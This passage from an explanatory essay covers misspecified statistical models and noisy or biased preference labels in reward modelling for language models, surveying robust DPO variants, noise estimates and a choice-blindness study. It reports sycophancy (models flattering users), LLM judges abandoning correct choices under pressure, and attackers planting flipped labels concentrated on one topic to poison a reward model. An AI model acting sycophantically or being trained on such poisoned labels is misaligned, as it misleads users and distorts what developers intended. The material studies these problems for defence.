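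For a straight line with normal errors of constant size, minimising the divergence means minimising the average squared vertical gap between the line and the true curve. The stone falls 5t² metres in t seconds, so the best line is 5t − 0.83 over the first second and 15t − 10.83 between one and two seconds. If the measurements are spread symmetrically around a time m, the slope is 10m, so it depends on when the student measures.

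*Models as Approximations I* (Buja, Brown and colleagues, 2019) proved that the least squares line depends on the distribution of the inputs if and only if the true relation is not linear. Two studies with the same variables and the same model can therefore find different slopes even when the underlying relation is identical. *Models as Approximations II* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2016) turned this into a definition, calling a regression quantity *well specified* if it doesn't depend on the distribution of the inputs.

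A robust loss does not help with the stone. If the student minimises absolute distances or Huber's loss over the first second, the slope is still exactly 5, because the curve bends symmetrically around the middle of the interval. With absolute distances, the line sits 10 cm lower than the least squares line, so its prediction for three seconds drops from 14.17 to 14.06 metres, slightly further from the 45 metres the stone has actually fallen.

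Robust methods do better when the true relationship departs from a straight line only in a small part of the range. Suppose a spring stretches 2 mm per kilogram for loads of 1 to 8 kg, but stretches 24 mm at 9 kg and 32 mm at 10 kg because the metal is giving way. Least squares through the origin gives a slope of 2.45. Huber's loss with a cut-off of 0.5 mm gives 2.05, and least trimmed squares on the best eight points gives exactly 2. The last two readings are correct, but the robust methods treat them as contamination because they are off the line. Whether this is an improvement depends on the purpose. The robust slopes are right for ordinary loads, but at 10 kg they predict a stretch of about 20 mm. Least squares predicts 24.5 mm, which is closer to the measured 32 mm.

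### Correct intervals around a doubtful quantity

Another technique with "robust" in its name deals with wrong models directly. It leaves the estimate alone and corrects its standard error. According to the theorem in Breheny (2025), in *Likelihood theory*, a set of lecture notes, the maximum likelihood estimate varies around the pseudo-true parameter with a variance of roughly

B⁻¹MB⁻¹ / n

B is the average curvature of the log-likelihood at the pseudo-true parameter, and M is the variance of its slope across observations. If the model is correct, B and M are equal and the formula reduces to the usual B⁻¹/n. The formula is called the *sandwich variance* because M sits between two copies of B⁻¹, and researchers report its square roots as "robust standard errors".

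For the slope of a fitted line the two formulas are easy to compare. With r_i for the residuals and x_i for the inputs, measured from their mean, the squared standard errors are

usual: Σr_i² / (n Σx_i²)

sandwich: Σr_i²x_i² / (Σx_i²)²

The sandwich gives more weight to residuals at distant inputs, which also have more effect on the slope.

Suppose the student measures the stone without error at 100 random moments in the first second. The fitted slope still varies with the moments chosen, because each set covers the curve a little differently. The usual standard error is about 0.13, but the correct value is about 0.16, which the sandwich formula gives. The 95 percent interval then runs from about 4.7 to 5.3. A second student, measuring between one and two seconds, gets an interval from about 14.7 to 15.3. Each interval is valid for its own pseudo-true slope.

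The correction can be larger in real data. Buja and colleagues related the number of homeless people in 505 Los Angeles census tracts to features of the tracts. For the percentage of industrial buildings, the correction raised the standard error from 0.32 to 0.59, so the estimate was 1.5 standard errors above zero instead of 2.8. Robust standard errors are common in political science. King and Roberts (2015), in *How Robust Standard Errors Expose Methodological Problems They Do Not Fix*, found them in 66 percent of the regression articles that the *American Political Science Review* published between 2009 and 2012.

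The statistician David Freedman thought much of this pointless. His *On the So-Called “Huber Sandwich Estimator” and “Robust Standard Errors”*, which first appeared in 2006, argues that the sandwich adds little when the model is nearly right, because the usual standard errors are then nearly right too. If the model is seriously wrong, the sandwich may correct the estimated variance, but the parameter is likely to be meaningless, except perhaps as a description of the data. The method also ignores bias, which may be large.

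A model can also be only partly wrong. The relation may be a straight line, as assumed, while the scatter around it is larger at some inputs than at others. The slope then still describes the relation correctly, but the usual standard error is wrong, and the sandwich estimator corrects it. King and Roberts accept this but point out that other results from the same model stay wrong. Suppose a model predicts 52 percent of the vote for a Democrat and assumes a scatter of 4 points everywhere, although the scatter in districts of this kind is only 2. The model gives the Democrat a 69 percent chance of winning when the true chance is 84 percent, and robust standard errors don't correct this. King and Roberts treat a gap between the usual and robust standard errors as a warning that the model needs repair, and they advise changing the model until the gap closes.

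Buja and colleagues answer Freedman that flawed models are a fact of life, either because nobody notices the flaw or because a simple model is useful. The best approximation is then not wrong in itself, but it needs an interpretation. Theirs starts from pairs of observations. Each pair defines a slope,

b_ik = (y_i − y_k) / (x_i − x_k)

and the least squares slope is the average of all these slopes, with weights proportional to (x_i − x_k)². For the stone, b_ik is the average speed between two moments. The slope of 5 is thus an average of average speeds, and it happens to equal the stone's average speed over the first second. That is a perfectly sensible thing to want to know.

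The interpretation is sometimes of little use. If someone throws a ball upwards and measures its height at even intervals from one second before the peak to one second after, the upward and downward speeds cancel and the slope of the fitted line is zero. Buja and colleagues themselves mention such a parabola and expect the issue to remain controversial. In his research notes, Shalizi still lists the interpretation of parameters in wrong models among the things he wants to understand better (*Misspecification in Statistical Models*, 2026).

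The reply to Freedman works when the analyst wants a summary of the data and states the range it covers, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how far the stone will have fallen after three seconds.

The two kinds of robustness can also conflict. The sandwich formula for a slope involves fourth powers of the data, where the usual formula involves only squares, so a few extreme points can distort its result badly. In the Los Angeles data, the sandwich standard errors were about 80 percent larger than the usual ones for industrial buildings and about 50 percent larger for vacant ones. When Buja and colleagues switched to an outlier-resistant regression, the gap for industrial buildings vanished but the gap for vacant ones remained. This suggests a few unusual tracts caused the industrial gap and something more widespread caused the other, although they call such evidence anecdotal.

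### Quantities that nobody observes

The slope of a line at least describes something in the data. Often the analyst wants a *latent variable*, which is not in the data and has to be inferred using the model. One example is a person's *utility*, the strength of their preference for each option. In *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, Steinhardt argues that a model can accurately predict what people do and still give the wrong value for such a variable. He is concerned with AI systems that infer human values from behaviour.

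One of his examples is a shopper whose taste for cold drinks depends on the temperature, which the data don't include. Suppose that the shopper's utility favours a cold drink over a hot one by 2 units on warm days and a hot drink by 2 units on cool days, and that the probability of each choice follows the logistic function. The shopper then picks the cold drink 88 percent of the time on warm days and 12 percent on cool days, or 50 percent overall if half the days are warm. A discount on the cold drink worth 1 unit of utility raises these figures to 95, 27 and 61 percent.

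An analyst without temperature records fits a model with one average preference and one effect for the discount. The best fit is a preference of 0 and a discount effect of 0.45. These values reproduce the 50 and 61 percent exactly, but the discount's true effect is 1 unit. For a heatwave without a discount, the model predicts that half the purchases will be cold drinks, but the actual share will be 88 percent. If the shop tends to offer its discount on warm days, the analyst will attribute some of the weather's effect to the discount.

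Down-weighting outliers can't fix this, because no purchase is an outlier. Steinhardt says, roughly, that calling a variable "the utility function" doesn't make it one. He proposes calling a parameter value good if it predicts well in many different situations, including ones that have not occurred, but admits that it is unclear how to train a model for situations nobody has observed.

One reader of his essay objected that an AI capable of scientific research would not keep fitting a line to an obvious parabola, but would try other curves and soon find the right one. This objection is fair for the stone but weaker for the shopper, because the wrong model already predicts the recorded choices perfectly, so nobody has a reason to look for another.

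### How much of a shift the guarantee permits

Robust methods can help when the model is slightly wrong, because a small enough error in the model counts as contamination. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2019), in *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics*, give a guarantee that doesn't require the contamination to come from bad data points. It assumes that the true distribution belongs to a known family and that the observed distribution is within total variation distance ε of the true one. The estimator picks the member of the family closest to the observed distribution. That member and the true distribution are both within ε of the observed distribution, so they are within 2ε of each other. The error can't exceed the largest error possible between two members of the family that are this close.

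For the crate, it is possible to calculate what such a guarantee is worth against a shared error. Two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and centres δ apart have a total variation distance of

2Φ(δ/2) − 1

For δ = 0.25 this is 0.10. An adversary who replaces a tenth of the readings can move the median to the 60th percentile, and by the same reasoning the median's worst bias at a distance ε is

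b = Φ⁻¹(1/2 + ε)

At ε = 0.10 this gives 0.25 standard deviations.

| Shared shift (standard deviations) | For a scale with a standard deviation of 150 g | Total variation distance | Median's worst bias at that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.067 | 10 g | 0.027 | 0.067 |
| 0.25 | 37.5 g | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 75 g | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 150 g | 0.38 | 1.19 |
| 1.35 | 202 g | 0.50 | unbounded |
| 2 | 300 g | 0.68 | unbounded |

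If the scale reads 37.5 grams heavy, the guarantee holds but allows a bias of the full 37.5 grams. The median and the mean are both off by exactly that much. At a given distance, a small shift shared by all the readings is close to the worst case for the median. The more general bound of Zhu and colleagues is even looser, at about 0.50 standard deviations for the same case.

Other changes to a tenth of the distribution could move the mean by any amount, so the median still has an advantage over the mean against small departures from the model in general, but it has no advantage against a shift.

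Once the shift exceeds 1.35 standard deviations, the distance passes one half and the theory gives no bound on the error. If a scale reads 300 grams heavy, the median is still off by only 300 grams, but the theory doesn't guarantee this.

Total variation poorly captures a small error in every reading, because it measures how much probability has moved but not how far. Zhu and colleagues also study the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance that the points of one distribution must move to produce the other. If a scale reads 2 kg too high, the Wasserstein distance between its readings and those of an accurate scale is exactly 2 kg, however small the random errors are. The resulting guarantee for the mean is trivial, because moving the points by 2 kg on average moves their mean by at most 2 kg.

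The theory has more to offer for other quantities. If someone moves 1 percent of the points by 10 standard deviations, the average movement is only 0.1, but the average square of the readings roughly doubles. Zhu and colleagues designed estimators that limit such damage to second moments and regression lines. *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* (2023) treats outliers and small movements together. If ρ is the size of the movement, the bound on the error has the form

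constant × (ρ + a term for the outliers)

A robust method can keep the outlier term small, but the ρ stays in the bound in full.

### Visible and invisible misfit

The data can reveal that the model is wrong for the stone, but not for the shopper. The line fitted to the first second runs 83 cm below the stone's true position at both ends and 42 cm above it in the middle. A plot of the residuals shows this bend, and adding a t² term to the model removes it, which using the median would not have done.

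A misfit is harder to see when the data cover a narrow range or the noise is large. Between 1.0 and 1.1 seconds the best line is never more than about 8 mm from the curve, so measurement errors of a few centimetres would hide the bend in any sample of ordinary size. Yet the same line predicts a fall of 26 metres after three seconds, which is 19 metres too little. Buja and colleagues warn that residual checks also lose power as the number of inputs grows, because the residuals of large models tend to look the way the model assumes, whatever the true errors are like.

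A misfit can appear only when the model has fewer free parameters than the number of measurements it must fit. Suppose we weigh a 70 kg crate on the scale that reads 2 kg heavy, then a 50 kg crate, then both together. The readings are 72, 52 and 122 kg. On an accurate scale the first two readings would add up to the third, but 72 + 52 is 124, so something is wrong, and a constant error of 2 kg explains it. If the scale instead reads 3 percent too high, the readings are 72.1, 51.5 and 123.6 kg. These add up exactly, so no amount of weighing these crates on this scale will reveal the error.

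Economists call a model with such spare claims *over-identified*. *The purpose of an estimator is what it does* (2025) examined 36 papers from the *American Economic Review* that used one common family of fitting methods, and found 22 with over-identified models. Researchers commonly fitted a model to only some of its implications. This may be a sensible way to choose which features of the data a wrong model should match, but researchers can't detect errors from implications they don't check.

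An analyst who only needs to predict what the data record can also combine several members of a wrong model family instead of finding the right model. *Misspecification in Prediction Problems and Robustness via Improper Learning* (Marsden, Duchi and Valiant, 2021) compares forecasters who may do this with forecasters who must make each prediction with a single member. Over n predictions, forecasters restricted to single members can lose at least about √(γn) more than the best fixed member, where γ is the total variation distance between the model and the truth. Forecasters who combine members can hold this extra loss to about d log n for a model with d parameters. With one parameter, γ = 0.1 and 10,000 predictions, the extra losses are roughly 32 and 9, leaving out constant factors. Combining members helps predict observed outcomes, but the analyst can't use it to work out what the shopper's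 discount is worth.

Preference labels can contain both kinds of misfit. Suppose raters prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A, each time in 70 percent of comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model can't represent a cycle, so its best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50 percent for every pair. With enough labels, the difference between 50 and 70 percent becomes clear. The misfit is detectable because the model has to fit three win rates with only two independent score differences.

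If the raters have no such cycle but give A 1 extra point for its confident tone, A's leads over B and C both rise by 1 and the gap between B and C stays the same. The three gaps are still consistent with one another, so the model fits the labels perfectly.

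## How well do robust methods handle noisy preference labels?

*Flip noise* reverses preference labels at random, at some rate η that is the same for every pair. If raters prefer response A to response B with probability p, A wins a recorded comparison with probability

(1 − η)p + η(1 − p) = η + (1 − 2η)p

At a flip rate of 20 percent, a 95 percent preference shows up in the data as 77 percent and a 73 percent preference as 64 percent. Flips draw every probability towards one half but can't carry it across as long as η is below one half, so the preferred response still wins most of its comparisons. This makes flip noise a mild kind of corruption, and more data can make up for it. Finding out which of two similar responses raters prefer takes about 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many labels as it would without flips. That is 2.8 times as many at a rate of 20 percent and 25 times as many at 40 percent.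 (Removing the flips recovers p, including any bias that the raters share.)

The order is reliable only for responses that raters compare directly. Suppose A's score is 4 points above D's, B's is 1.9 above C's, and C's is 1.9 above D's, so A is 0.2 above B. Raters compare A with D, B with C, and C with D, but never A with B. With 20 percent flips, an uncorrected Bradley-Terry fit puts A only 1.32 above D. It puts B 0.95 above C and C 0.95 above D, for a total of 1.91, so B now ranks above A. This happens because flips shrink large gaps proportionally more than small ones. A reward model mostly scores responses that nobody has compared, so a correction can be worth making even at moderate flip rates.

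### Two corrections from 2024

Many corrections build on *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. The older method trains the language model to earn a high reward, with a penalty of strength β for drifting from its starting version. That problem has an exact solution: each response's starting probability is multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is its reward, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Solving for r gives

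r(y) = β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + a constant

where π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives to response y, and π_ref(y) is the probability under the starting model. The constant is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels in a comparison. Developers can therefore put this r straight into the usual loss, −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), and adjust the language model itself.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed *provably robust DPO* in 2024. Write ℓ(A, B) for the DPO loss when the label favours A over B. The corrected loss is

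[(1 − η) ℓ(A, B) − η ℓ(B, A)] / (1 − 2η)

Suppose the rater preferred A. The recorded label favours A with probability 1 − η and B with probability η. When we average the corrected loss over these two cases, the ℓ(B, A) terms cancel, leaving ℓ(A, B). So minimising the corrected loss on noisy labels is, on average, the same as minimising the ordinary loss on clean ones.

But most data sets have only one label per pair. For a single label, the corrected loss falls without limit as the gap between the two scores grows. A large network that trains for long enough can therefore keep lowering the loss by fitting every label, including the flipped ones.

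*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, by Bukharin and colleagues, also dates from 2024 and gives each label its own error term δ_i:

Σ −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected + δ_i) + λ Σ |δ_i|

The penalty λ keeps most of the error terms at exactly zero. For λ between 0 and 1, an error term becomes positive only when the model gives the recorded label a probability below 1 − λ, and it then raises that probability to 1 − λ. This caps the pull of any single label on the fit at λ, so the method is a version of Huber's loss. The cap also distorts the fit on clean data, because some upsets occur under the Bradley-Terry model even when every label is correct, and the cap discounts those too. With λ = 0.6, a response that truly wins 73 percent of its comparisons gets a fitted win rate of 78 percent.

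Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) report in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* that this method's guarantees hold when the number of outliers grows more slowly than the number of labels. The share of outliers must therefore shrink towards zero as the data set grows, which is a stronger requirement than in Huber's model.

### Flips that depend on the pair

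A rater is more likely to slip when comparing two long, similar answers than when one answer is obviously rude. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, therefore give each pair its own flip rate η_i and minimise

−log(η_i + (1 − 2η_i)p_i)

where p_i is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. A logistic function estimates η_i from features of the pair, such as the length of the responses and how probable the language model finds them. Training alternates between this function and the language model.

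The table compares the pull of a single label under four losses. The flip rate is 20 percent for the losses that use one. Under ordinary DPO, a label's pull is at most 1.

| Probability the model gives the recorded label | 1% | 50% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Provably robust DPO | 1.32 | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| Sparse error terms, λ = 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Loss of Xu and colleagues | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.01 |

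Ordinary DPO gives the most weight to the labels that the model rates least likely, and under flip noise those are often the flipped ones. Provably robust DPO adds a constant 1/3 to every label's weight. The loss of Xu and colleagues gives such unlikely labels almost no weight, much as Tukey's redescending estimator treats distant readings, and it also depends on a good starting point. With 20 percent of the labels flipped in one data set, the trained model ranked 97 to 99 percent of test pairs correctly when the flip function had a warm-up phase, and 77 to 85 percent when it didn't.

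A more basic difficulty is that the data don't determine p_i and η_i separately. A 64 percent win rate may come from a 73 percent preference with 20 percent flips or from a 64 percent preference with none. Xu and colleagues prove that their loss leads to the right preferences if the flip rates are right, and that the flip function converges quickly if the preferences are right. Neither theorem covers the practical case, where both start out unknown.

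Their tests nevertheless show large gains. The next table gives the percentage of test pairs that a small language model with a billion parameters ranked correctly after training on UltraFeedback, a data set of AI-generated ratings.

| Share of training labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 68.2 | 61.8 | 58.6 | 55.4 | 51.9 |
| Provably robust DPO | 70.1 | 65.9 | 61.7 | 56.9 | 47.7 |
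| Loss of Xu and colleagues | 73.1 | 67.2 | 69.8 | 71.0 | 70.8 |

No method could do this well without far more data if 40 percent of the labels were flipped at random. The flips in this test followed a rule. A logistic function of features like those in the method gave each pair a flip probability, and every pair above 80 percent had its label reversed. The flip rate among those pairs was therefore 100 percent, which completely violated the assumption behind provably robust DPO, while the new method could learn the rule and undo it. Xu and colleagues did make the task harder by letting their flip function use only length. The test is good evidence that an analyst can correct patterned errors after guessing roughly what they depend on, but it provides little evidence about errors with an unknown pattern.

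The quality of the generated text improved less consistently. On UltraFeedback, another AI compared the small model's responses with those of its starting version, and the small model's win rate was at most 3.3 points higher than with the next best method. With an 8-billion-parameter model and 40 percent of the labels flipped, the lead was 12 points.

### Leaving out labels that don't fit

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, discard suspicious labels instead of modelling the errors. They use *optimal transport*, the calculation behind the Wasserstein distance, to match labelled responses to the reward model's predictions with the smallest total mismatch. The mismatch is large if the two texts differ in meaning or if the label and the prediction disagree. Ordinary optimal transport has to match every label, but their version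 matches only a share κ and leaves out the labels with the largest mismatch, much as least trimmed squares fits only the h closest points.

They tested this on ratings of single responses, reduced to "high" or "low", with 20 percent of the training labels flipped. The mean squared error on clean test labels fell from 0.083 to 0.063 on one data set, from 0.120 to 0.107 on a second and from 0.089 to 0.057 on a third. The best competing method came close, at 0.066, 0.108 and 0.062. Leaving out labels without comparing the meaning of the texts gave 0.065, 0.109 and 0.062, so leaving out labels accounts for most of the gain. A 7-billion-parameter language model trained on the resulting rewards was also slightly safer, with its score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, rising from 0.727 to 0.745.

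Pan and colleagues assume that a clean label usually agrees with the labels of similar responses. They concede that this may fail when the noise looks like a systematic pattern in clean data.

In robotics, *RoDiF* (Vatsa, Xie and Jin, 2026) uses each label to rule out policies that would rank the two robot runs the other way. A single wrong label could rule out the right policy, so the method discards policies conservatively. One conservative rule is to judge each policy against a batch of labels. If at most 3 of 10 labels are wrong, the right policy agrees with at least 7, so the learner discards only policies that agree with fewer. Vatsa and colleagues assume no particular noise distribution and report strong performance with 30 percent corrupted labels. Under the Bradley-Terry model, however, even honest raters can exceed a limit of 3 in 10, because they choose the worse response 38 percent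 of the time when its reward is 0.5 lower.

All these methods require some knowledge of the corruption.

| Method | Assumption about the bad labels | What the analyst supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Provably robust DPO | Random flips at one rate | The flip rate |
| Sparse error terms | Few bad labels, of any kind | The penalty λ |
| Pair-dependent flips | Flips depend on known features of the pair | The features, and a reasonable starting model |
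| Partial transport | Bad labels disagree with those of similar responses | The share to leave out |
| Voting | Limited share of bad labels in each batch | An upper limit on that share |

### How many labels are wrong?

Pan and colleagues estimated the noise in five public data sets with Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that disagree with a trained model's predictions. They used the share of labels flagged as their estimate.

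| Data set | Source of the labels | Items checked | Flagged | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 125,334 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.8% |

The high estimates probably overstate the noise. Taken literally, the last figure would make SHP almost worthless, because labels carry no information when half of them are flipped. HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons published by Anthropic, has 160,800 training pairs, exactly half the number of items in the table. Pan and colleagues therefore seem to have checked single responses, each labelled by whether it won its comparison. A good response that lost to a better one would then look like an error. Flagging also counts close calls and honest disagreement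 as noise.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, estimates the noise in HH-RLHF at only 10 to 15 percent, because Anthropic's researchers agreed with the annotators about 63 percent of the time. This figure depends on assumptions too. If every pair had a clear winner and both groups made independent errors at the same rate, 63 percent agreement would imply an error rate of about 25 percent. Wu's lower estimate makes sense only if many of the disagreements concerned pairs without a clear winner. Partial transport would leave out 10 to 15 percent of HH-RLHF on Wu's estimate, but 39 percent on the other.

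Errors can also go unnoticed for a long time. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that people found only by inspecting the data by hand, months after its release. Correcting the bug changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples.

### Raters who didn't notice a swap

Wu also tested whether raters notice when somebody swaps their choice. In *choice blindness* experiments, which began with pictures of faces, people choose one of two options and then explain their choice while looking at the one they rejected. Wu recruited 50 people online and gave each of them 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. After half of the choices, Wu showed them the chosen response on a new page and asked for a reason. Four of those pages instead showed the rejected response, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

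Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91 percent went unnoticed, and 39 of the 50 people caught none of their four. One participant had chosen an explanation of how Lucifer came to share the name "morning star" with Venus. The page then showed the other response in its place, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The written reasons were more mixed than you would expect from the headline figure. In 42 cases they fitted the swapped response, in 71 they were too vague to fit either, and in 69 they fitted the response the participant had originally chosen. Language models did the initial sorting. So in about a third of the swaps, people seem to have remembered their real choice but not objected.

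The 91 percent suggests that asking raters to look over their own labels would catch few mistakes, although the page displayed only one response, and a rater who can still see both might notice more. The figure is not an error rate for preference labels, because the participants had made their choices before the swap. Better evidence about label errors is that participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56 percent of the time, barely more than chance.

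Language models used as judges had a different weakness, in that they often changed their choices under pressure. Wu told fifteen of them, without pressure, that they had preferred the response they had rejected. Nine almost never accepted the false report as long as their earlier answer was still in the conversation. But when Wu reported the choice correctly and urged the judge to reconsider, the typical model changed its choice 91 percent of the time.

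### Training on swapped labels

Wu then measured how wrong labels affect reward models by randomly swapping 10, 20, 30 or 50 percent of the labels in HH-RLHF and training two models on the result, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. The *reward margin* is the average amount by which a model scores the chosen response above the rejected one on test pairs. It halved at about 16 percent swaps for the small model and 33 percent for the large one. The small model's accuracy fell only slightly, by 0.9 points at 10 percent swaps, 2.5 at 20 percent and 4.5 at 30 percent, and it reached chance only at 50 percent.

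The flip formula predicts much of this. For close pairs the fitted gap shrinks in proportion to 1 − 2η, so it halves at a flip rate of 25 percent. A gap of 3 points halves at about 15 percent. The large model kept its margin for longer than the formula predicts. The order of the two responses stays the same, so accuracy holds up. A halved margin therefore doesn't by itself show that the model has learned the wrong preferences. Still, with 10 percent of the labels swapped, the small model ranked 11 percent of the test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels, although some of that may be ordinary variation between training runs.

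In another test, Wu chose which 30 percent of the labels to swap. Swapping the pairs with the widest margins left the signal largely intact, while swapping the closest pairs nearly destroyed it. After the closest pairs were swapped, the small model ranked 40 percent of test pairs differently, almost as many as after 50 percent random swaps. Neither case is flip noise as the formula defines it, because every label in the chosen group was wrong. Wu argues that close pairs contribute most to what the model learns. This may not be the whole explanation, because under the Bradley-Terry loss a wrong label on a clear pair should affect training more than one on a close pair. If the result holds elsewhere, it is worrying, because raters are most likely to mislabel close pairs.

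Random swaps also made the models rely more on length. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 without swaps to 0.29 with 30 percent of the labels swapped. At 50 percent, where the labels are coin flips, the model's ranking of the responses had a correlation of 0.39 with their length. Such labels favour neither long nor short responses, so this preference must come from the network or the training procedure. The flip formula describes only the labels, so it doesn't predict what a network will base its scores on when the labels contain little information.

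Wu also used the reward models for *best-of-N selection*, which generates N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. For each of 200 prompts, the corrupted models chose among up to 64 responses, and the model trained on unswapped labels graded the choices. Selection with the original labels raised the grade by 0.335. The gain shrank as the share of swaps grew, and it disappeared at 50 percent. The corrupted models' own scores for the selected responses didn't reveal the shrinking gain. They rose with N in every case, because the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first 32. The grader was also trained on HH-RLHF, so the test measures how far the corrupted models departed from the original labels, not how good the responses were.

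Other studies disagree about how much harm random flips do. Wu cites a 2024 finding that reward models tolerate flip rates of up to 30 or 40 percent. Xu and colleagues cite another 2024 study in which a 10 percent increase in flips could cut the trained model's win rate by 30 percent. Pairwise accuracy may be too coarse a measure of what later training needs. Statistical tests detected even Wu's 10 percent swaps, but only by comparing several models trained on the swapped labels with others trained on the original ones. Developers rarely have a clean set of labels for such a comparison.

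### Deliberate corruption

Huber's contamination model fits best when someone deliberately plants a small share of bad labels, because it allows for the worst case. An attacker can do far more damage than random error with the same number of flips. If two responses, A and B, are equally good, random flips leave them tied. An attacker who reverses a tenth of the labels, always in favour of A, raises A's share of wins from 50 to 60 percent, which gives it a lead of 0.4 points.

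Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study an attacker who sees each honest label and may flip up to C of them. In each of K rounds, an agent acts and receives one label, which compares its behaviour with a fixed reference. If the aim is a high average reward, the total shortfall compared with the best policy is at most of order

(d/κ) × (√K + C)

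where d is the number of features that determine the reward and κ is the smallest slope of the function that turns rewards into preferences. Dividing by K gives the average shortfall per round, which is proportional to 1/√K + C/K. More rounds shrink the first part. The second is the corrupted share, and it stays, just as the median's bias stays in proportion to ε. If the aim is instead to do well in the worst tenth of outcomes, the corruption term becomes ten times larger.

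The method gives less weight to unfamiliar comparisons, which are the leverage points of this problem, because a false label has the most influence where there are few similar comparisons to offset it. Ni and Lai assume that the reward is a linear function of known features and that the analyst can supply a valid upper limit C.

Adding raters doesn't remove the corruption term either. Shi and colleagues consider M sources of labels, each of which may depart from an ideal rater's probabilities by a total of ω over K rounds. Their bound on the total shortfall is of order √(K/M) + ω. With 10,000 rounds and ω = 200, going from 4 sources to 100 reduces the first term from 50 to 10 but leaves the second at 200. They prove that no algorithm can avoid this dependence on ω in the worst case. Pooling all the labels as if they were unbiased can produce a much larger shortfall, of order ω√K, capped at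 K.

A large reward model can be vulnerable even when only a small share of the whole data set is corrupted. One percent of a million labels is 10,000. If an attacker puts all of them into a topic with only 5,000 honest labels, two-thirds of the labels on that topic are false. A model with a few parameters for all topics would hardly change, but a large network can learn a separate preference for that topic, based mostly on the attacker's labels.

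## Which errors in human judgment do most raters share?

If raters like flattery, their honest labels favor flattering answers just as an attacker's planted false labels would, and none of the honest labels stands out from the rest.

Let s measure how flattering a response is, and suppose that every rater adds b points for each unit of flattery. (The algebra is the same for length or any other feature.) A response with a true score of r then seems to be worth r + bs, so the chance that a rater prefers A to B is

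P(A preferred to B) = σ(Δr + bΔs)

where Δr = r_A − r_B and Δs = s_A − s_B. These labels fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with r + bs as the score. With enough labels, a reward model that can recognise flattery will predict every win rate correctly, even for new pairs, so no test of fit can find a fault. But it has learned r + bs, and the developers wanted r.

Real raters don't all have the same b. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) let each rater k add a personal bonus θ_k to any response with a given attribute. They proved that if enough raters have judged the same pairs, the labels determine the difference between any two raters' bonuses but not the average bonus. Adding c to the true score of every response with the attribute and subtracting c from every rater's bonus doesn't change the scores the raters perceive, so the labels stay the same. For example, three raters with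 bonuses of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 for flattery that is truly worth nothing produce the same labels as three with bonuses of −0.2, 0 and 0.2 for flattery that is truly worth one point.

Ferrara and colleagues also simulated 60 raters with known bonuses for responses signed with certain kinds of first name. For the two attributes they tried, the bonuses they estimated from the labels correlated with the true ones at 0.95 and 0.98. Adding a constant to every estimate doesn't change the correlation, so it can be nearly perfect even when the average bonus is unknown.

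### Correcting for noise makes it worse

If one unit of flattery replaces the confident tone in the earlier example and b = 1, the flattering answer wins 62 percent of comparisons even though it is 0.5 points worse. An ordinary fit therefore puts it 0.50 points ahead.

Suppose the developers believe that accidents reversed 10 percent of the labels, when they reversed none. To estimate p, the win rate without these reversals, the developers solve 0.622 = 0.1 + 0.8p and get p = 0.653, which corresponds to a lead of 0.63. The correction increases the error from 1.00 to 1.13 points, and a higher assumed flip rate increases it further.

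| Assumed flip rate | "Clean" win rate of the flattering answer | Fitted lead | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 65% | 0.63 | 1.13 |
| 20% | 70% | 0.87 | 1.37 |
| 30% | 81% | 1.43 | 1.93 |

The correction treats some of the minority's labels as accidental errors, but here the minority is right. The sparse error terms described earlier also treat some of these labels as accidental errors, but to a lesser extent, giving a lead of 0.56 with λ = 0.6.

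Correcting for accidental label flips doesn't remove a bias that raters share, even when the assumed flip rate is correct. If accidents had reversed a tenth of the labels, an uncorrected fit would give the flattering answer a lead of only 0.40. The correction would raise the lead back to 0.50, which is further from the truth, because the accidental flips had cancelled part of the bias.

A noise correction moves every win rate away from one half, so it strengthens the majority's preference, which sometimes helps. For example, if the flattering answer is worse by 2 points, most raters still prefer the other answer, but the fitted deficit is only 1.00. Assuming a 10 percent flip rate raises the fitted deficit to 1.32, which is closer to the true value of 2.

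The damage from a shared habit therefore depends on the size of b, and the evidence about b differs a good deal from one habit to another.

### Agreement with the user

*Sycophancy* is a language model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user when it shouldn't. A common explanation is that raters reward it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Sharma and others, which found that raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

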